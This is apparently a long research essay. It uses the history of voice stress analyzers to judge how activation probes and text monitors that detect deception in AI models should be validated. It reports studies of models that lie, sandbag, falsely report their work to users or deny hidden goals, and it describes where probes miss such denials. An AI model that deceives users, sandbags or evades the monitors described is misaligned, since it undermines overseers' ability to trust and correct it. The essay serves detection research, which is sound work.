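# Lessons from voice stress analysis for validating deception detectors on AI models

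## How voice analyzers and AI deception detectors work, and how their accuracy is scored

Voice stress analysis (VSA) refers to methods that infer stress from the sound of a person's voice, and then infer deception from the stress. Companies have sold VSA products to police, insurers, employers and governments since the early 1970s, but independent tests have mostly found that the products do not detect lies. In the last few years, AI safety researchers have started building deception detectors for the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Many of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Some probes score very well on benchmarks. VSA products also came with impressive accuracy figures, so their record helps show what evidence a probe should have before anyone acts on its output.

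Researchers fit a probe to examples they have labelled honest or dishonest, and they usually publish their tests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also released their training data and finished probes. Voice products use proprietary rules. When Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) tested two of them on arrestees in Oklahoma for *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, the maker of one had not yet released its exact method for scientific review. Because the methods differ, the failures of voice stress analysis are not evidence that probes fail. The comparison is about validation, or how to find out whether a detector works.

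### Voice products and their buyers

The best-known early device was the Psychological Stress Evaluator (PSE), which Dektor Counterintelligence and Security of Springfield, Virginia, introduced around 1971. A polygraph examiner has to attach sensors to the subject to record breathing, pulse and sweating, but the PSE needed only the voice. According to Time's *Big Brother Is Listening*, its inventors believed it could detect lies in recordings without the speaker's cooperation or even presence.

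Two later products matter most for the research. The National Institute for Truth Verification (NITV), a private company despite its name, launched the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) in 1988 and released a notebook-computer version in 1997. US police use it more than any other voice product. In the mid-2000s a department paid roughly $11,500 for the software, a laptop and six days of training for one officer. Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), made by the Israeli firm Nemesysco, was sold in Britain as part of a package called "voice risk analysis". Damphousse and colleagues found that it cost about $25,000 with training in the United States. LVA reports more than deception, and such programs may also report uncertainty, anxiety or sexual arousal. It is still on sale. *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a notice from the South African reseller iOCO, promotes it for hiring, fraud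 detection and call centres, where staff can watch a display of the caller's emotions during the call. The American Polygraph Association's *Review of Voice Stress Based Technologies* counts at least ten voice devices on the US market, plus free software and phone apps, though the association represents a competing trade.

The newest products work without an examiner. AC Global Risk, a California company founded in 2016, sold an automated interview (The Intercept, 2018). The client helps write a set of yes-or-no questions, each person answers them in a ten-minute session that can run over the phone, and the software places the person on a scale from low to high risk. The chief executive put the accuracy above 97 percent, but the company published no white papers to support its research claims. It now does business as Clearspeed (Inknowvation). Clearspeed says on its website that it ignores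 what people answer and analyzes only the voice, which it assesses against "a proprietary data set developed over a decade" that outsiders cannot see. Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* lists the US Defense Department, US intelligence agencies and the insurer Allianz among its users. However, the Pentagon agency that vets people for security clearances said that its project to modernize the polygraph involves no vocal analysis, as Sternstein (2026) reported in October in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*.

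Clearspeed's *Frequently asked questions* lists voice stress analysis as a different technology, and according to a Deutsche Bank profile of the company, the purpose "is not to detect deception" but to assess risk. Calling it risk assessment does little to change the validation problem. An insurer that uses the score to decide whose claim to investigate is still judging honesty from the sound of a "yes" or "no", and someone still has to check how often that judgment is right.

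### From a lie to a chart

Voice analysis is based on the idea that lying causes stress and that stress changes the voice, in the classic account by altering tiny tremors in the muscles. The software measures this change, and the examiner or the program infers from it that the person lied.

The CVSA program filters each spoken answer into a waveform on the screen. A shape like an upside-down V counts as unstressed, and a flatter one, like an upside-down U, counts as stressed. The examiner mixes three kinds of question. Some are irrelevant ("Is your name...?"), some concern the matter under investigation, and some are control questions, for which the examiner tells the subject to lie about something they both know, such as whether the subject has ever driven over the speed limit. If the answers about the matter under investigation look more stressed than the instructed lie, the examiner calls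 them deceptive. NITV's trainers ask for at least two rounds of questions and for a second examiner, unfamiliar with the case, to read the charts independently. The result therefore depends a good deal on human judgment.

The weakness of inferring deception from stress has long been public knowledge. Bell (1981) reviewed ten years of the device he had helped invent in *PSE (Psychological Stress Evaluator)*, and he acknowledged in the abstract that the PSE, like the polygraph, needs some way to distinguish the stress of a significant lie from other stress. *Voice Stress Analyzer Instrumentation Evaluation* (Hollien and Harnsberger, 2006) makes the same criticism of voice stress analyzers in general. The devices typically treat the effects of stress on speech as a direct sign of deception, although people can be stressed while telling the truth and calm while lying. Nemesysco responds that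 LVA can identify the cause of the stress as well as its presence, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

### From labelled examples to a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far. A probe is meant to detect dishonesty from the activations, which works only if they contain a usable trace of it.

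*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest account of the procedure. Google has put such probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. They are meant to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not models that are lying, but the steps are the same.

Hollinsworth and colleagues first assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether it contains a knowing falsehood, a statement the speaker believes is false. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a one-word reply. Because "Yes" is honest only after a true answer, the probe cannot classify the reply from the word alone.

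The researchers then run every transcript through the model and save the activations. Kramár and colleagues save them from one layer near the middle of the model, while Hollinsworth and colleagues save them from six layers spread between 30 and 90 percent of the way through.

Next comes the fitting. In the simplest case the probe averages the activations over the tokens of a transcript into one list of numbers $\bar{x}$ and computes a score

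$$s = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A standard optimization routine adjusts $w$ and $b$ until dishonest examples score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. This is ordinary logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, also test something cruder that needs no optimization at all: take the average activation of the deceptive examples, subtract the average of the honest ones, and measure how far a new example lies in that direction. Either way the probe picks up whatever separates the two piles of examples, which may be honesty or, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found for many published probes, something that merely went along with it in the training data.

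The last step turns a score into a decision. The user picks a threshold $\tau$, and the detector flags every case with $s > \tau$. Users usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, set it at the 99th percentile of the honest cases' scores, so that one honest case in a hundred is flagged.

Probing methods vary. Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a question at the end of a finished transcript ("Did you respond truthfully?"), insert first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and use the difference between the two probe scores. This cancels out anything about the conversation that shifts both scores equally. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, score every token the AI agent wrote and keep only the highest score, so a single suspicious phrase can flag a whole run. They also replayed transcripts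 from Google's Gemini through a smaller model whose internals are open to anyone, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Outsiders who want to probe a commercial model have little choice but to do this, because the company that runs it doesn't share its activations.

### Text monitors

The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's output and actions and rates how suspicious they look. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, the monitor gets the transcript up to a given step, without the agent's private reasoning, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A threshold turns that score into a flag, as with a probe. OpenAI uses this type of monitor on its own coding agents. After a session ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's models, reviews the agents' actions and reasoning and passes suspicious cases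 to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

A text monitor needs only a prompt, not activations or a training set of labelled lies. But Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. They also found that probes were less reliable when inputs differed from the training examples, for instance when they were much longer, and they regard language models as more robust to such differences. They got their best results by using the probe's score for clear cases at either end of its scale and the language model for the uncertain cases in between. This combination used the language model less than 10 percent of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

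Another difference is that probes use a model's activations, while text monitors use only its text. Suppose two models deny having a hidden goal in identical words, but one of them has such a goal. A text monitor given only the denials cannot tell them apart, but a probe might if the activations differ. Such cases are the strongest reason to want probes to work, but they also make probes hard to check, because a person reading the transcript cannot tell the denials apart either.

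### Scoring a detector

To score any detector, a tester needs cases in which an independent fact, called the ground truth, establishes who lied. In a hypothetical example, a detector processes 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, with its threshold fixed in advance.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest statements | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

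The base rate is the share of lies among all the statements, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. It describes the test material, not the detector. Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Machine-learning papers call this recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that the detector flagged, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Some studies instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, here 95 percent.

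Positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged statement is a lie. The detector raised 125 flags and 80 were correct, so its positive predictive value is 64 percent. This is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which also has the 80 caught lies as its numerator but divides them by the total number of lies instead of the total number of flags. If lies become rarer and the detector doesn't change, sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, but positive predictive value falls, often steeply. Damphousse and colleagues use a similar measure, the false positive index, which is the number of false alarms for each lie caught. In the table it is 45 divided by 80, or about 0.56.

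Percent correct is the figure most likely to appear in an advertisement, and the least useful. The detector in the table classifies 935 of 1,000 statements correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 900 correctly.

These numbers all come from a single threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might flag 50 lies and only 9 honest statements. Its sensitivity would drop to 50 percent and its false positive rate to 1 percent, while its positive predictive value would rise to 85 percent. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect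 detector. The table's statements make 90,000 pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the lie scores higher in 85,500 of them.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when few false positives are allowed. Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents everyday chores in simulated apps and looked for runs in which the agent's report to the user contained an explicit falsehood. Their probe for these false reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 at a false positive rate of 1 percent, 21 at 2 percent, and all 37 at 5 percent. The false reports scored higher than nearly all the honest cases, but a few honest cases scored higher than most of the false reports, so a threshold strict enough to exclude those cases also missed most of the false reports.

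Zhang and colleagues set their threshold to give a 1 percent false alarm rate on single turns, but they counted detections over whole runs, which averaged 16 turns in their benchmark. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, an honest run of that length would have about a 15 percent chance of triggering at least one.

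## Is there a signal, and is it specific to lying?

An AUROC measures how well a detector sorted the cases in one test, but not which signal it used to sort them. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. For a lie detector, this requires that lying produce a signal, that the signal reach the recording in a form an instrument can detect, and that it change quickly enough to show up in a single answer. Nothing else can produce the same change, or the detector will flag honest people too.

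Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) concluded in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* that the theory behind the CVSA and similar devices has no scientific support, and that LVA hardly has a theory. They argued that researchers should establish whether a product has a sound theoretical basis before measuring its accuracy, and complained that the voice literature had mostly measured accuracy first.

### Tremor in the arm and in the larynx

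The PSE, the CVSA and similar products rely on a theory about microtremor. A muscle under steady tension trembles slightly, roughly 8 to 12 times a second (hertz, or Hz). If the muscles that produce the voice also tremble, its pitch should waver at the same rate, too faintly to hear. In the usual version of the theory, stress suppresses the tremor, so a voice without the waver is a stressed voice. NITV's website gave a different version, in which lying raises the tremor's frequency.

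Vendors credit the theory to Olof Lippold, a physiologist at University College London, who described the tremor in Scientific American in 1971. Lippold worked on muscles of the leg, arm and fingers, and studied how the tremor changed with tension, muscle temperature and blood flow. He thought it came from a feedback loop that fine-tunes movement, much as a room's temperature drifts up and down around a thermostat's setting. Eriksson and Lacerda went through many of his group's papers from 1952 to 1983 and found nothing that pointed towards lie detection. The makers of one analyzer, the Diogenes Lantern, credited his 1970 paper, which is about the middle finger of the left hand, with discovering the tremor in the human voice.

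Shipp and Izdebski (1981), reprinted in Polygraph's *Special Edition* (2002), looked for the tremor in the larynx itself. They inserted hooked-wire electrodes into two of a young man's laryngeal muscles and recorded his biceps for comparison. The biceps showed a clear peak of electrical activity at 9 Hz, so the equipment could detect normal tremor. The laryngeal muscles, recorded while he held a vowel, showed no peak between 1 and 20 Hz. In ordinary conversation, the signals changed too fast for the researchers to analyze.

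This is thin evidence against a tremor in the larynx, since it comes from one-second stretches of recording from a single person. Inbar and Eden (1976) had reported a tremor of 10 to 20 Hz during sustained vowels, but they had put their electrodes on the skin of the neck, and Shipp and Izdebski doubted that the signals came from the larynx. The signals tracked a resonance of the vocal tract that has little to do with laryngeal muscles. Eriksson and Lacerda suggest that the larynx might tremble at some other frequency, as the eye muscles do at around 84 Hz. So nobody has good evidence that the tremor exists in the larynx, but it hasn't been ruled out.

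Even a real tremor would be hard to use. One cycle at 10 Hz lasts a tenth of a second, which is longer than most speech sounds, and the muscles of the larynx often have to readjust several times in that time. The known influences on tremor also work slowly. Cutting off a muscle's blood supply takes 30 to 60 seconds to damp the tremor fully, but a CVSA examiner wants to read stress from a single "yes" or "no".

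### What the analyzers respond to

Engineers can test the instrument separately from the physiology by feeding it artificial sounds. Haddad, Walter and colleagues (2002), in *Investigation and Evaluation of Voice Stress Analysis Technology*, did this at the US Air Force Research Laboratory with the Lantern and with Vericator, which uses Nemesysco's LVA technology. NITV, which makes the CVSA, declined to take part. The team generated tones at 80 and 160 Hz, to stand in for the basic pitch of a voice, and made the pitch waver between 1 and 25 times a second. An analyzer that measured microtremor should have given a different reading when the pitch wavered 8 to 12 times a second, but the readings hardly changed. A tone that wavered by 1 Hz once a second produced nearly the same result as one that wavered by 4 Hz, 25 times a second.

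Late in the project, the engineers worked out that the Lantern instead measures changes of energy between 20 and 40 Hz in the envelope of the speech, which is the outline of its loudness over time. This reflects how abruptly a person starts and stops speaking. They wrote a program to do the same calculation, and it reproduced the Lantern's charts.

The CVSA did better at detecting a wavering pitch. Eriksson and Lacerda wrote that nobody had tested it for this, but Cestaro (2002) had done so at the US Defense Department's polygraph school, in *Test of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) Theory of Operation*. He fed it steady tones, which correspond to stressed speech in the theory, and tones that wavered at 10 Hz, which correspond to relaxed speech. The steady tones produced flat traces and the wavering ones produced regular peaks, as NITV says they should. Cestaro noted that this proves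 little. It doesn't establish that the voice contains a microtremor, that stress weakens it, that lying weakens it, or that any such tremor is strong enough for the CVSA to register.

There is better evidence that stress changes the voice in some other way. John Hansen, a speech engineer who wrote an appendix to the Air Force report, could distinguish several kinds of stressed speech by combining features such as pitch, duration, loudness and the shape of the sound spectrum. He thought it unlikely that any single feature would be enough. He couldn't test for deception, because he had no suitable recordings of lies.

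The PSE may have picked up some of this. Brenner, Branscomb and Schwartz (1979) showed 16 students four digits at a time and had them say the digits back at a fixed pace, adding 0, 1, 3 or 4 to each. In 15 of the 16 students, PSE stress scores tended to rise with the number added. The average score was about 12 points higher for adding 4 than for adding 0. However, the word spoken affected the score more than the arithmetic did. "Five" averaged 70 points and "eight" averaged 35. An examiner who compared freely worded answers could easily mistake a difference between words for a difference in stress.

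In their other experiment, 20 students tried to conceal their answers to personal questions, such as their mother's first name. Each student repeated five possible answers to each question, and the interrogator ranked the answers by the stress in the student's voice. The true answer ranked first 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. So the same device responded to difficult arithmetic but did not detect concealed information. Brenner and colleagues noted in the industry's favour that even if the microtremor theory is false, something else could link small fluctuations of pitch to stress, and the device could be measuring that.

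That defence would support the devices as stress detectors but not as lie detectors. Haddad and colleagues concluded that the Lantern and Vericator do recognize stress, mainly because both indicated it in the relevant answers of two murder suspects who later confessed. They had no innocent suspect under the same pressure for comparison. James Masucci, a police investigator who used the Lantern for the project, reported several cases in which a suspect failed all the questions about the crime but turned out not to have committed it.

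### Thorns and plateaus

Nemesysco claims instead that LVA finds traces of brain activity in the voice. Its founder, Amir Liberman, published most of the program in a 2003 patent, and Eriksson and Lacerda reconstructed the calculations from the patent.

A computer stores sound as a row of numbers, called samples, each of which gives the air pressure at one instant. LVA counts two shapes in this row. A thorn is three neighbouring samples in which the middle one is higher or lower than both others. A plateau is a run of 3 to 20 samples in which each differs from the next by less than a set threshold. Suppose a fraction of a second of speech gives the first row below, and the threshold is 1. A recorder that samples half as often would keep every second value, starting with either the first or the second.

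| Recording | Samples | Thorns | Plateaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling rate | 2, 6, 3, 8, 8, 8, 8, 5, 1, 4, 7, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Half the rate, starting at the first sample | 2, 3, 8, 8, 1, 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the rate, starting at the second sample | 6, 8, 8, 5, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the full row, the thorns are at 6, 3, 1 and 7, and the four 8s form the plateau. Sampling half as often removes most of them, although the speech is the same. The counts also depend on the recording's precision and the choice of threshold. Eriksson and Lacerda therefore describe the program's output as little more than statistics on artefacts of digitization.

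The dependence on timing may explain why Vericator gave inconsistent results in the Air Force tests. When Haddad and colleagues played the same distorted recording into it repeatedly, it could report truth on one run and a false statement on another. They didn't identify the cause, but Eriksson and Lacerda point out that exactly when sampling begins can affect the result.

The program counts thorns and plateaus in some neutral speech to set a baseline, and compares later statements with it. It shows the user the average number of thorns as "emotional stress", the average number of plateaus as "cognitive stress", and the average length of a plateau as "thinking level". A final lie score below 50 means untruthful, 50 to 60 sarcasm or humour, 60 to 130 truthful, 130 to 170 inaccuracy or exaggeration, and above 170 untruthful again. The patent gives no reason for any of these assignments. When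 Eriksson and Lacerda ran an interview with a Swedish politician through their version of the program, it returned untruthfulness and low stress. When they swapped the labels, it returned truthfulness and high stress, which was just as believable. The program would process the sound of a barking dog or an idling car in the same way.

Eriksson and Lacerda worked from the patent, not the product. Nemesysco complained that their article was defamatory and inaccurate, and the publisher then withdrew the electronic version. Eriksson and Lacerda had anticipated part of this objection. They had read correspondence between the company and an independent test team that discussed functions and thresholds, and it matched the patent. Unless the program has since changed a great deal, LVA can compute its counts, but there is no reason to connect them with the speaker's state of mind.

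### Truth and falsehood in a model's activations

A probe needs a similar chain of evidence. The model has to represent somewhere whether a statement is true, and the probe has to recover this from the activations it receives. The probe's score then has to rise more when the model asserts something it represents as false than when it writes fiction, plays a character or merely receives a longer prompt.

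The evidence for a signal inside AI models is much stronger than the evidence for the microtremor theory. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within a fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, so models seem to have something like a shared representation of truth. But the probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on "expectation-inverted" lying. Training on all the domains restored strong performance. The paper's conclusion is that a model contains a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

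A model's activations can contain information about deception that a given probe doesn't use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in a small Llama model and applied it to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.606. A second probe, trained on sandbagging examples but restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most, reached 0.869. Those directions therefore contained information that could detect sandbagging, but the first probe had relied on the wrong ones.

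They then searched for a subset of directions that did transfer, using labelled sandbagging examples to choose the directions but still training the probe itself on role-playing. About 14 directions were enough for it to score nearly as well as the probe trained on sandbagging. The original probe had given most weight to other directions, which appeared to encode surface features of the role-playing scenarios, though this interpretation rests on a language model's descriptions of examples.

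Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) had already used a simple test to show the problem. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a probe that measures truth should reverse its output when a statement is negated. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: an earlier team's probes misclassified negated versions of statements from their own training data. Presumably the probes had learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as how familiar a sentence is, but doesn't reverse with negation. Later researchers found that deception probes also flag fiction and role-play. One of them, Levy (2024), thought such a probe was better described as distinguishing the recall of facts from other tasks. The detector responds to something that lies share with honest behaviour, which is much the same fault as Masucci's with innocent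 suspects.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to keep the truth of the statement out of the probe's training. They gave a model the same fact twice, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a deceptive one. They discarded the last five tokens, so the probe was trained on something like "The blue whale is the..." without the word that made the sentence true or false. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5 percent. The figure for the instructions was almost the same in a larger Llama model.

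The authors infer that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. They may be right, but the result also fits a probe that has learned to recognize when a model is following an instruction to play a dishonest character, which is different from deceiving a user on its own initiative. *Rift* tried to avoid this problem.

*Rift* (2026) first tested models that the experimenters had given the false answer. It then tested models in a bluffing game, where they had to make the user believe something false but could invent the lie themselves. Every invented lie had a higher "residual rank", a measure computed from the activations, than the corresponding truthful answer. The rank rose further when the researchers told the model to act naturally and avoid suspicion. This further rise might mean that hiding a lie takes extra internal work and makes the lie easier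 to detect, but the instruction also made the prompt longer, and residual rank can increase with length alone. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't attribute the whole increase to concealment. The comparison between lies and truthful answers is sounder because their lengths nearly matched, although the model lied because the game required it to.

### Different kinds of deception

Results from 2026 mostly suggest that dishonesty doesn't produce a single internal signal that might let a probe trained on simple lies find subtle ones. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and trained a separate probe on each. On ten test sets, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single specialized probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best one for each test set gave 0.797. The last figure is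 somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test results. But the pattern makes sense, since probes trained on lying under pressure did best where models had lied under pressure. The standard probe had scored 0.374 there, which is worse than guessing.

According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the additional training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations. A probe validated on one version of a model could therefore fail on the next, even though the lies look the same.

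A subtler problem is that a probe may detect a model's response to text containing a lie rather than a decision to lie. Zhang and colleagues used a stand-in model to probe Gemini's transcripts, and the stand-in hadn't produced any of the lies. Anything the probe detected was the stand-in's response to a text in which another agent misreports its work. This may be perfectly good for auditing, and Zhang and colleagues claim only that the signal is associated with judged falsification. But the method is closer to a text monitor than to a measurement of the liar's internal state. Ordinary probes may have the same problem, because a model also processes its own words, and the probe may be picking up its response to them instead of the decision to lie.

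Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on models with hidden goals. In an enterprise-customer setting, the probes flagged 94 percent of false denials, with a false positive rate of 2 percent. In a free-tier setting, at the same false positive rate, they flagged only 2 percent of the models' denials of their own goals. The probes may have missed lies that the models represented as false. Or the models may not have represented the denials as false in that setting, in which case the denials were untrue but not lies. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies.

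### Changing the activations

AI researchers have an important advantage over phoneticians, because they can alter a representation inside a model and see whether the model starts telling the truth. This lets them test whether the representation plays a part in lying or only accompanies it. Phoneticians can't alter the tremor in a suspect's larynx to run the same test.

One method is steering. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes how to find a direction to steer along. Researchers run the model on pairs of truthful and deceptive examples, subtract one set of activations from the other at the last token, and take the direction along which the differences vary most. They scale this to length 1, which gives a steering vector $v$. While the model is generating text, they replace its activations $h$ at each token with

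$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. If the model then lies more or less often, and still writes coherently, the direction has some influence on lying.

Other methods target individual components of a model. In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activations from an honest run into a dishonest one, or the reverse, and see whether the answer changes. In zero ablation, they set a component's output to zero. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) used causal methods like these to understand lying in simple settings, then steered models to be more honest in complicated ones. This is evidence that at least some of the internal features involved in lying carry over from simple settings to complicated ones.

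However, the features that work best for steering are often not the ones that work best for detection. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one domain changed behaviour more effectively than general ones, although probe makers would want a general direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes on both instructed and spontaneous lies by models, and also found a mismatch between what detects deception and what controls it. An accurate probe may therefore be measuring a by-product of lying. Such a probe can still work when the by-product is present, but other kinds of lie may not produce it.

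Causal tests also don't show that a detector is accurate. Even if pushing a model along some direction makes it lie, a model that lies on its own may not have moved along that direction, and an honest model sometimes may. Ruling out these possibilities requires measuring the detector's accuracy on honest and dishonest cases. Many probes have had no causal test at all. Yoo and Skapars, for instance, say they didn't remove their promising directions from a running model to see what would happen.

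### Does the mechanism have to come first?

Eriksson and Lacerda compare testing the accuracy (which they call "reliability") of an invalid lie detector to running experiments on the precision of horoscopes. If the principle behind a detector has no basis, testing its accuracy is a waste of time. LVA is their strongest example. Anyone with some training in speech science could have read the patent and predicted that it would fail before a police force or insurer had spent anything on it, and no accuracy figure from the company should have outweighed that prediction.

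The rule works less well for the CVSA and its relatives. The direct evidence on tremor in the larynx consisted of a few small studies that disagreed. The Lantern turned out to measure something other than what its makers claimed, but a device can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, as Brenner and colleagues saw in 1979. The CVSA passed Cestaro's electronic test. The main evidence against these products as lie detectors is that they failed when independent researchers such as Damphousse and colleagues checked them against known lies. Eriksson and Lacerda cite those studies to complement their own argument.

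A detector with an unknown mechanism can be useful if people have tested it well on the kind of case where they will use it, so the strict version of the rule is wrong. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test set and applied them to the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Someone whose cases all resembled one of those sets could use such a probe without knowing what it measures.

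An accuracy test supports claims about cases like the ones tested, but judging which other cases are similar in the relevant way requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Yoo and Skapars's role-playing probe did badly on sandbagging, with no prior sign that it would. The people who most want probes hope to catch a capable model that is concealing a goal of its own, and they have few confirmed examples of that to test on. They therefore have to rely more on evidence about the mechanism than someone screening thousands of routine reports, where a person can check a sample of the verdicts.

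## How a study knows who lied

If a study's labels for who lied are wrong, or if the detector helped produce them, the study's accuracy figure can be misleading even when the rest of the work is careful. Researchers who test people mostly take their labels from instructions to lie, investigators' conclusions, physical evidence or confessions. The faults of each source are clearest in research on the polygraph, which records different signals than a voice analyzer does but needs the same kinds of labels.

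### Labels from the laboratory and the case file

In a typical laboratory study, the experimenter tells some volunteers to carry out a mock theft and deny it, and an examiner tests them alongside volunteers who stole nothing. The experimenter therefore knows exactly who lied, but these lies may not resemble those told in real investigations. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, points out that a student who fails the test suffers no real consequences, has no reason to learn how to beat it, and takes it immediately after the mock crime. Police often test suspects long after the event, when the suspects have already denied it many times.

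It isn't clear which way the low stakes of laboratory studies bias their results. Higher stakes might make liars react more strongly, or they might make frightened innocent people react like liars. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that theory and basic research didn't settle which. It still says laboratory figures are likely to be too high, partly because medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations.

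Real cases have real stakes, but the researcher has to establish who lied. A researcher can adopt the conclusion of the police, a court or a senior examiner, but any of them may have relied on the detector or on the same rumours as the original examiner. *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing* (Ruscio, 2005) recounts a 1986 experiment by the television programme 60 Minutes. Three polygraph firms each tested four employees of a photography magazine about the supposed theft of a camera. Nothing had been stolen, but the programme hinted to each firm that a different employee might be guilty. Every examiner picked the employee named in the hint and expressed complete confidence.

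Asking a second examiner to check the first doesn't establish who lied, because the reviewer's view is itself "just an opinion about ground truth" (*The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, 2024). Court records are better but still imperfect. *A true denial or a false confession?* analyzed them thoroughly for every case and still conceded that it had not objectively established who told the truth.

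Physical evidence from outside the deception test avoids the circularity. Damphousse and colleagues compared what arrestees said about recent drug use with urine tests, which no examiner's opinion could influence. Urine tests cover only a narrow range of lies, though, and they can show that a denial was false but not that the person knew it was false. People usually know whether they have used drugs recently, but AI models often say false things by mistake, so a false statement is much weaker evidence that a model lied.

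### Why confessions make a test look better

Many field studies of the polygraph use confessions to determine who lied. Iacono explains how this hides errors. Police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence. They test suspects until one fails, then interrogate that person. If the person is guilty and confesses, the case can enter a study as a correct verdict. If the person is innocent, they usually don't confess, the police may never test the other suspects, and nobody discovers the mistake. A guilty suspect who passes also rarely confesses, because the police don't interrogate them in this way.

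Researchers often have a second examiner rescore the charts without knowing the facts of the case. This doesn't help. Examiners score charts very consistently, so the second mostly repeats the first one's verdict, and the selection has already removed the cases in which that verdict was wrong.

The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, in which 30 percent of those who fail the test later confess, but only 10 percent of those who pass do. A researcher who counts only confessed cases would get the results below. The second and third rows are the committee's calculations, and the first is an added example of a test no better than a coin toss.

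| Guilty suspects who fail the test | Confess after failing | Confess after passing | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45 | 15 | 50% | 75% |
| 200 | 60 | 10 | 67% | 86% |
| 240 | 72 | 6 | 80% | 92% |

If nobody confesses after passing, because the police interrogate only the people who fail, measured sensitivity is 100 percent in every row.

Ruscio describes a real case of this error. Murray (1989) reported on 552 suspects, of whom 239 failed a polygraph test. Of these, 104 confessed under questioning and 3 were cleared when someone else confessed, as were 18 of the suspects who had passed. Murray reported an accuracy of 99.4 percent by counting every verdict as correct except the 3 known errors. But confessions had settled only 125 of the cases, so he had no confirmation for the other 427 verdicts. Ruscio notes that a coin toss might have done equally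 well, since many guilty suspects would have confessed after "failing" that too. Studies linked to NITV, the maker of the CVSA, also rely on confessions.

Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does Confession Criterion Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught by other means, and found no difference in scores or decisions. This suggests that confessors are not always unusually easy to detect. But the comparison can't show how the test did on guilty people whom nobody caught, and Krapohl et al. accept that confessions can still contaminate a poorly controlled sample.

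A confession is more useful when the test didn't prompt it. Iacono and a colleague worked with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police on cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph, and looked for confessions later in the investigation. The polygraph had been right about only 57 percent of the suspects these confessions cleared. The researchers couldn't estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police generally stopped investigating once someone failed. Even an independent confession can be false, and Ruscio mentions people who trusted the polygraph enough to doubt their own memory.

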